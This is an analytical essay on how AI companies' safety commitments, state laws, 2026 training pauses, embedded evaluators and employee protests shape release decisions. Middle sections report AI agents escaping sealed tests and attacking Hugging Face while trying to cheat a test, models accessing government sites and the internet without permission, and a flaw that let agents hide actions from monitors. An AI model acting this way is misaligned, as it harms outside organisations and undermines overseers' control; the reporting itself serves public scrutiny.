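OpenAI broke a safety commitment that specified an amount. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new team studying how to control AI far more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that it had never received anything close to the 20%.

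The promise was vaguer than it looked. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that power grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total by the end. The company could also have claimed that it planned to deliver most of the amount in the last year. The team's leaders complained and resigned, but they could not demand a share at any particular time because no contract gave the team that right.

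A company can also weaken a policy by changing the people who carry it out, even if the text stays the same. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) worried that no single team now had a complete view of those risks.

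OpenAI denied the Financial Times story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn the story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, so they disagree partly about what counts as a team. Jain may well be able to see all the risks together from her position, but it matters more whether she has enough people to question the company's estimates and whether she can delay a release, and OpenAI's statement covered neither.

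### What changes when a policy has legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. (California's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.)

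SB 53 still lets companies rewrite their frameworks, but if a change is material, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. A company also does not have to use its best-known safety policy as its SB 53 framework. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so failing to carry out a plan in that policy does not automatically breach SB 53.

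The fines are small compared with the gains. In the two-month example, the company is $2 billion better off if it skips the tests, so even with the maximum fine for each violation, a court would have to find 2,000 violations to deter it. The law is more likely to work through publicity, or through employees and lawyers who take a legal duty more seriously than a blog post. But it may also give companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their promises.

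New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. Like California, New York leaves companies to write and revise their own safety frameworks. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, the only part that would have limited what a company could release regardless of its own policy, was removed in negotiations with the governor.

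Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company ran two months of undemanding tests and called them thorough, while a state official reading the published framework would probably miss it. But the audits can be no stricter than the rules they check, and they will start two years after California's law took effect.

GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is the best argument that voluntary policies achieve something. In 2026 Anthropic could abandon its promise to pause, but it could not take back the idea it had helped to spread, that developers should publish safety rules.

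There is no such federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Its terms go further than SB 53, which does not require an auditor. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignores the accord risks the president's displeasure, which may be a strong incentive to comply but could disappear under the next president.

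### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic says it wants regulation, but in 2026 it privately circulated a draft federal bill that many safety advocates attacked once it leaked. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects most to the rules for halting the training of a dangerous model. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the regulator's expertise.

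A stop order would expire after 45 days, so two months of tests would outlast it, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. The standard of proof is a bigger obstacle. The draft refers to a "present or impending" danger, and Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly qualify. A 0.1-point difference in the chance of a disaster, as in the example, would almost certainly not persuade the court.

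The draft would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and test results, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin says this would undo most of the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft also listed the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the leaked text did not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would technically have kept the power. Wiblin finds it hard to see why the clause was there unless Anthropic meant to take that power away.

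Wiblin grants that Anthropic has one good reason to limit federal officials, which is that some people in the Trump administration have been openly hostile to the company and could use a broad power to halt training to extract political concessions. The Pentagon's supply chain designation makes that fear understandable. But the fear supports having a careful court and doesn't justify taking powers away from the states too. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that a dangerous project wouldn't keep running just because the Commerce Secretary failed to act.

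Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, though he attributed the problem to communication. The company has said it will rewrite the section on state powers. According to Wiblin, the changes it has described would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have an off switch, but would not let them order a company to stop training a model.

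## Who decided when companies held back models in 2026?

Published policies rarely require a company to stop, yet three companies held back models or interrupted training in 2026. Anthropic kept one model off general sale and later suspended some tests and training. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model, and Meta said it had delayed a model. Most of these decisions came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies have disclosed little about who made the decisions, and none is known to have said how much it lost in sales.

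### Anthropic restricts Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. In internal tests the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so it could have been a powerful tool for hackers. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that restrict the riskiest cyber, biological and chemical requests. According to NPR, the original Mythos was still available only to partners when Anthropic went public.

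Most customers therefore waited roughly two months for a model of this class, about as long as the extra tests took in the earlier example. The wait probably cost Anthropic less than delaying the model for everyone would have, because the partners could use Mythos and other customers could buy Anthropic's older models. The announcement was also good advertising, since customers and future shareholders learned from it how capable Anthropic's technology was.

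No published rule is known to have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The company had dropped its promise to pause two months earlier, and the model had not yet done any known harm to outsiders. According to Gadinis, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust agreed on the delay while they felt they were ahead.

Delaying a release costs a company less when it is ahead of its competitors. In the two-month example, most of the cost is sales lost to competitors. If no competitor has a comparable model, waiting costs the company less than it gains from the lower risk, so a company that is well ahead can hold back a model out of self-interest. Anthropic's founders may have had better motives, but the Mythos decision can't show that they did.

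### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Hundreds of AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The agents were trying to cheat on their test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

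OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. On the night of 6 August, it also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

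On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level, but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

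A written rule did require part of this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Both Forlini and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) report that the framework committed OpenAI to slowing or pausing Astra's development. OpenAI followed the rule before it was certain that the rule applied, at some disadvantage to itself.

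The framework explains the two-week pause less well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in the past tense. If it was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the main trigger was probably the attack on Hugging Face. The framework's rule on development did not cover the models that carried out the attack, because OpenAI had not rated any model Critical by then.

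OpenAI has not named the people who decided on either measure. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. So Altman, or executives who answer to him, presumably approved the pause. He announced it himself and wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). There is no public record of what the advisory group recommended or whether the committee asked for a pause.

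The cost is almost as unclear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for the company. The new monitoring may cost more over time, because it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The delay to Astra probably cost the most, but outsiders can't tell how long it was because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

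OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. It reported that in tests designed to tempt models into attacking systems outside their task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but an artificial test may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere, and OpenAI had another problem within weeks.

### A second pause and a shelved model

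On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release began, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) linked this pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past behaviour at the time and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

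OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had teams of agents attack its defences. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it closed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The public learned of this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's systems from a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders had therefore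 not confirmed all the repairs before training restarted, though the review took place earlier in the year and doesn't prove that the defences were inadequate on 1 October.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried that it would take unauthorised actions to finish them. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concern.

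This is the most impressive of OpenAI's decisions, because the company gave up a planned release before the model had reached customers. The framework probably required better safeguards, since it prohibits releasing highly capable models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". But Jain referred to a standard without saying who had set it, and it is not known whether she made the decision or only explained it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has since released the model.

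### Anthropic's incidents and Meta's delay

At the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident was in April. As at OpenAI, the models were supposed to be in sealed environments. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

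Anthropic is not known to have attributed either step to a written rule or said who ordered it. It had held back Mythos in April because of the model's hacking skills, but in the same period it had been running tests from which its models could reach real targets. Its leaders may have been more careful about what they sold than about testing, where a delay affects researchers before it affects customers.

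The evidence that Meta held back a model comes from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. He doesn't appear to have said how long the delay lasted. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so he could have overruled whoever proposed the delay.

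| Decision | Trigger | Harm to outsiders first? | Required by a written rule? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April | Hacking ability in tests | None known | No rule known | Founders, with the trust's agreement, by Gadinis's account |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Hugging Face attack, then early results on Astra | Yes | Only in part | Not disclosed |
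| OpenAI slows work on Astra, 7 August | Possible Critical rating | Not by Astra | Yes | Leadership, under the framework; no names disclosed |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and pauses some training, disclosed 31 August | Its models entered outside systems | Yes | No rule known | Not disclosed |
| Meta delays Muse, disclosed September | Safety and security concerns | None known | Unknown | Not disclosed |
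| OpenAI pauses training again, 20 September | Agents exceeded their limits | Yes | Possibly | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Not by this model | Probably | Not disclosed |

Of the decisions with known dates, only the restriction of Mythos came before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 before either model was known to have hurt anyone, but by then the company had seen what less capable models could do.

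Written rules had their clearest effect on Astra's development in August. OpenAI had decided years earlier that a model at this level would need special treatment, so nobody had to argue for that principle while a release was pending. But under the framework, the company's leaders still make the hardest judgement, which is whether the safeguards are good enough. More impatient leaders could have followed the same rule and released the model sooner.

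### Amodei's plan to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack hurt nobody, but Amodei warned against dismissing it for that reason or treating it as one company's failure.

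Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous system might behave. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm it, not that training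 should stop.

He left the other two steps to collective action because a company that slows down alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. OpenAI's leaders have a similar concern. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to coordinate the pace across companies and countries. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

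Competition law also gives companies a reason to be cautious about such agreements. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a joint slowdown could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

OpenAI paused training twice on its own, for about 25 days in total, and kept working on customer products during the first pause. A company can probably do this without its rivals' help. Leaving its best model unsold for two months while competitors sell theirs would be much harder.

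Altman endorsed the essay on X and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk supported Amodei too, but expected research to continue at the same speed. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were still in testing.

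In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that if Anthropic came to believe nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not say what evidence would convince him or who else could make that decision.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

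Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, and it has a reason to be lenient because it hopes to sell more services with Anthropic.

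METR, a nonprofit, has a better arrangement. Six of its researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers that information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are much better than in METR's November investigation, when Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public.

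OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert human control and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

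In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators receive what each assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow up an unexpected lead. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the company will treat this first phase as a step towards full access. That is still possible, since the agreements were only two weeks old at the start of December.

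The restriction on what employees say matters because staff often know which questions an outsider should ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

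Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but this makes oversight of the AI companies sound stronger than it is. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. An AI evaluator is there by agreement and can report a problem but not stop a training run.

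Evaluators also face technical limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. In the two-month example, an evaluator with full access might still be unable to say whether more tests would cut the risk by 0.1 points or 0.01, but it could find out whether the company had hidden the higher estimate from its board.

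### Good leaders or favourable conditions?

Some of the year's decisions support the view that the people in charge can be trusted. Anthropic restricted Mythos when no rule is known to have required it, and OpenAI slowed Astra before it was sure of the model's rating. Both companies also let in outsiders who could embarrass them. OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially hard to attribute to a comfortable lead, since Karpf had written eleven days earlier that Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game".

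But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. California's attorney general had served it with a subpoena that month, two months before suing the company, and the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump. Another attack by an OpenAI model could have brought stricter regulation and very large claims for damages. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was so high. Because OpenAI already couldn't serve all its customers, it probably lost fewer sales by delaying another model, though there is no evidence that the shortage influenced the decision.

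Caution after an accident may be sincere. Suppose the accident convinces managers that two months of tests would cut the risk of a disaster by 0.4 percentage points rather than 0.1. Waiting is then worth $4 billion to the company itself, more than the $3 billion it costs. A conscientious manager and a purely selfish one would both order the tests, so the decision is little evidence of which kind of manager is in charge.

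The public record also omits much of the information that would help tell them apart. For example, we still don't know which models OpenAI's safety committee formally asked the company to delay, and companies don't announce when they release a model over their researchers' objections. Leaders may therefore have been either more careful or less careful than the record suggests.

A company would give stronger evidence of good leadership if it held back a model that its own policy allowed it to release, even though it was behind its competitors and had not had a recent accident. Meta's delay might qualify, but the only known account of it is Zuckerberg's.

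## Can employees hold a company to its mission?

Researchers usually see a worrying test result before the board does, and a company cannot train its next model without its researchers. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the directors gave in within days. Those employees were protecting their company and their shares. No frontier AI company's staff have threatened to leave on that scale to win a safety measure that would cost them money.

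### Where the power comes from

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and several rich companies compete to hire them. A researcher who resigns can find another job quickly, and her old company loses knowledge that nobody wrote down. But one resignation rarely changes a decision. Suppose a company needs 80 of its 100 senior researchers to finish a model (the figures are invented). It can carry on if one leaves in protest, but it has to negotiate if 30 refuse to work until it agrees to two more months of tests.

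Each of the 30 employees has to believe that the other 29 will really leave. Microsoft made this easy to believe in 2023 by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI, but nobody has made such an offer to employees who want to delay a model's release.

Staff also know things that outsiders can't find out. In the two-month example, the safety researchers know whether they estimated the risk reduction at 0.1 points or 0.01, and they may know which figure the chief executive gave the board. A single employee can disclose this without organising colleagues, which is why companies try to control what employees say.

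### How shares change the incentive

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it went public, according to NPR, so their estimated $232 billion of equity averaged about $44 million per employee. The distribution is not known, but early employees probably own far more than recent hires.

If a two-month delay lowers the share price by 1 per cent, an employee with $44 million in shares loses $440,000. In the example, the tests are worth $20 billion to society, or about $2.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people. She would have to care a great deal about strangers to vote for the delay. Many people joined Anthropic because they care about others, but her shares still give her a financial incentive to find the lower estimate of the risk more convincing.

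The effect depends on when she can sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, so our employee could have sold $4.4 million of shares before tax, leaving $39.6 million exposed to the share price. A fall in the price costs her nothing if it reverses before she can sell the rest. The temptation to avoid a delay is strongest just before she can sell. Releasing shares in small steps over many years would weaken that temptation and make staff lose more from a later accident, but they would still have no financial reason to consider harm that the company never pays for.

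Money can also make protest easier, since an employee with $4.4 million in the bank does not need to fear unemployment. Unvested shares make protest harder, because anyone who leaves before they vest forfeits them.

Amodei wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity and that the company would match the pledges. If our employee has pledged half her shares, the 1 per cent fall costs her $220,000 and the charity another $220,000, before any matching. She has less to lose personally, but she can tell herself that the delay takes money from a good cause, perhaps from AI safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same temptation on a much larger scale. A charity can remove most of this temptation by selling the shares soon after receiving them.

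### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once used equity to keep former employees quiet. People who left had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. If they refused, they risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He would not sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

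Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then reported on company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the terms from its exit papers and began releasing former employees from the promise, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

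OpenAI could silence departing employees by threatening to take their shares, without actually taking any. Each employee who signed the agreement was one fewer person who could warn the public, and the secrecy clause hid how many had signed. One employee's refusal to sign and a set of leaked documents ended the practice, which suggests that it depended on secrecy.

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI that spring, wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Channel 24's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* recalls. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported this research, so his departure is poor evidence that they had neglected it.

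In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all from OpenAI, withheld their names. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and most of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

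### Letters and a resignation in 2026

Far more people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in the summer of 2026, including over 1,100 staff at the main AI companies by its launch. The letter called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang, a signatory at OpenAI, who put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier AI staff.

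A far larger share of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, but they had their own savings to protect. The signatories of the 2026 letter also demanded less. They asked governments to slow every company at once, so they were not asking their own employer to give up its lead, and they did not threaten to leave.

Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI also took Anthropic's side in the Pentagon dispute, signing an open letter in February 2026 that supported its limits on military use. Both companies later signed agreements for classified work. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had helped organise a demonstration outside its London office. After Google announced its deal, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She concluded that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer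 Who Quit Over Gaza*.

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew the most attention. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he quit in early September after four months. He wrote on X that both companies were gambling with people's lives in a race towards AI that improves itself. The post had 159 million views within days, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

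Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI too. He told *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" (Mills, 2026). His resignation was therefore a warning about incentives and revealed no misconduct.

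About four days later, Amodei published his call to slow down and Altman endorsed it. This was probably not due to Coxon or the 1,386 signatories alone, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the same people, and Amodei is very unlikely to have worked out a three-step plan in a few days. Staff probably made it easier for their leaders to say in public what some of those leaders already thought.

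### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three wanted companies to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the notes a model writes as it reasons. Newer designs may let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

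The dismissals resulted from a leak inquiry, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information described a technique that supposedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

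The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Managers told Wang she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and reported her mistake at once. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

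OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

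Wiblin thinks the different explanations look like pretexts. They are suspicious, but three people can each break a different rule, and a company that believes somebody is leaking its designs has a real problem. Balesni himself allowed for an innocent explanation. He wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by telling the three what they had done, even if it told nobody else.

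OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for warning the board about security.

The effect on other staff does not depend on OpenAI's motive. Suppose an embedded evaluator asks a researcher whether her team's risk estimate has changed. If she doesn't know which conversations could get her fired, her safest answer is a vague one. The three therefore wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.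 OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but saying so required nothing of it, and it was already preparing its November agreements with evaluators when the letter appeared.

Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the episode proves voluntary oversight fails, because a company shares only what it wants to. The evidence about these dismissals doesn't prove that much, but they are right that the company holds the power. An evaluator depends on employees to explain what the records mean, and the company can dismiss those employees.

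### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower law generally protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. In the two-month example, the company breaks no law by believing the lower risk estimate or by releasing the model, so a researcher who reports only that the decision is reckless may have no protection.

California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. Companies may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The act defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53 itself, for example by ignoring its published safety framework. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel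 and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, would probably not have qualified. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. A court would also have to decide whether a danger is "substantial" if two months of tests would reduce it by only 0.1 points. The researcher would have a much stronger case if the company's framework required the tests and managers skipped them, but not if managers had changed the framework first.

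A stock market listing helps staff in one respect, because federal law forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model thoroughly and a researcher knew that it hadn't, she could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law would protect her because she was reporting that the company had misled its shareholders, whether or not the model endangered anyone else.

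Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports that a company had failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure was legal. Congress is not known to have passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 if it has not passed by then.

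### When has protest changed a decision?

Wiblin argued in November 2026 that staff, journalists and campaigners who hold AI companies to account have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort they have put in. He gives two reasons. Many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff who come to see them as the villains will leave or never apply. The record partly supports him:

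| Dispute | What staff did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Google's drone-footage project, 2018 | Thousands signed a petition and some resigned | Let the contract lapse and published limits, which it deleted in 2025 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | One leaver refused to sign, and documents reached the press | Withdrew the terms within a week |
| Military use of AI, 2026 | Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed a letter | Both companies signed classified agreements |
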